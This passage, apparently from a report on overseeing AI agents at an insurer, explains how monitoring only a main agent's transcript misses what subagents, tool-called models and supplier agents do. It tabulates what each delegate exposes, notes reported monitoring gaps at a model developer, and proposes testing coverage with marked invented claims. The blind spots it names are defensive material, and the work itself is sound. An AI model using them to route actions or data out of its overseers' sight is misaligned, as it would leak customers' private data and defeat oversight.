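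A supplier that wants to keep its choice of model secret from customers and competitors could send the insurer a keyed hash of its record at the time of each check, and reveal the record and the key only if someone disputes the result. The insurer could then verify that the supplier hadn't rewritten the record after the complaint. This wouldn't stop a supplier from writing a false record at the start, but it would give an honest one a good way to protect its methods and still answer for its mistakes.

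### Does monitoring the main agent cover its delegates?

Organisations that monitor only the main agent's transcript may miss a bad delegation until a customer complains. The transcript includes the claims agent's message to the subagent and the summary that comes back, but not which files the subagent opened, which commands it ran or whether it started another subagent. As with audits that read only final answers, the transcript may show no problem even though private data leaked at an intermediate step.

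Monitoring therefore has to follow the work to each delegate:

| Delegate | What the insurer can monitor |
|---|---|
| Subagent in the insurer's harness | Every message and action, if the harness sends the subagent's transcript to the monitor |
| Model that the insurer's own code calls as a tool | The full request and answer, if the call passes through a gateway that records them |
| Advisor on the provider's servers | The advisor's name and token count, and its advice unless encrypted |
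| Supplier's agent | The message sent and the result returned |

Incomplete coverage is a problem even for companies that develop the models. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

More monitoring may mean that the monitor has to read several times as much text if each claim involves five subagents, and every transcript it stores is another copy of sensitive data. The insurer could use software to check every delegate's destination, model and file access, and have a model read full transcripts only when those checks find something unusual or the delegate handles health data.

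The insurer can test whether its monitor and signed log cover every delegate by using the same kind of marked, invented claim that it uses to measure leaks. It should send the claim through each kind of delegate, including a subagent started by another subagent, and compare the marks with the monitor's alerts and the log. If a mark reaches a delegate but doesn't appear in the log, the log isn't recording that route. The insurer should repeat the test whenever it updates the harness, because a routine update can change which delegates an agent uses.
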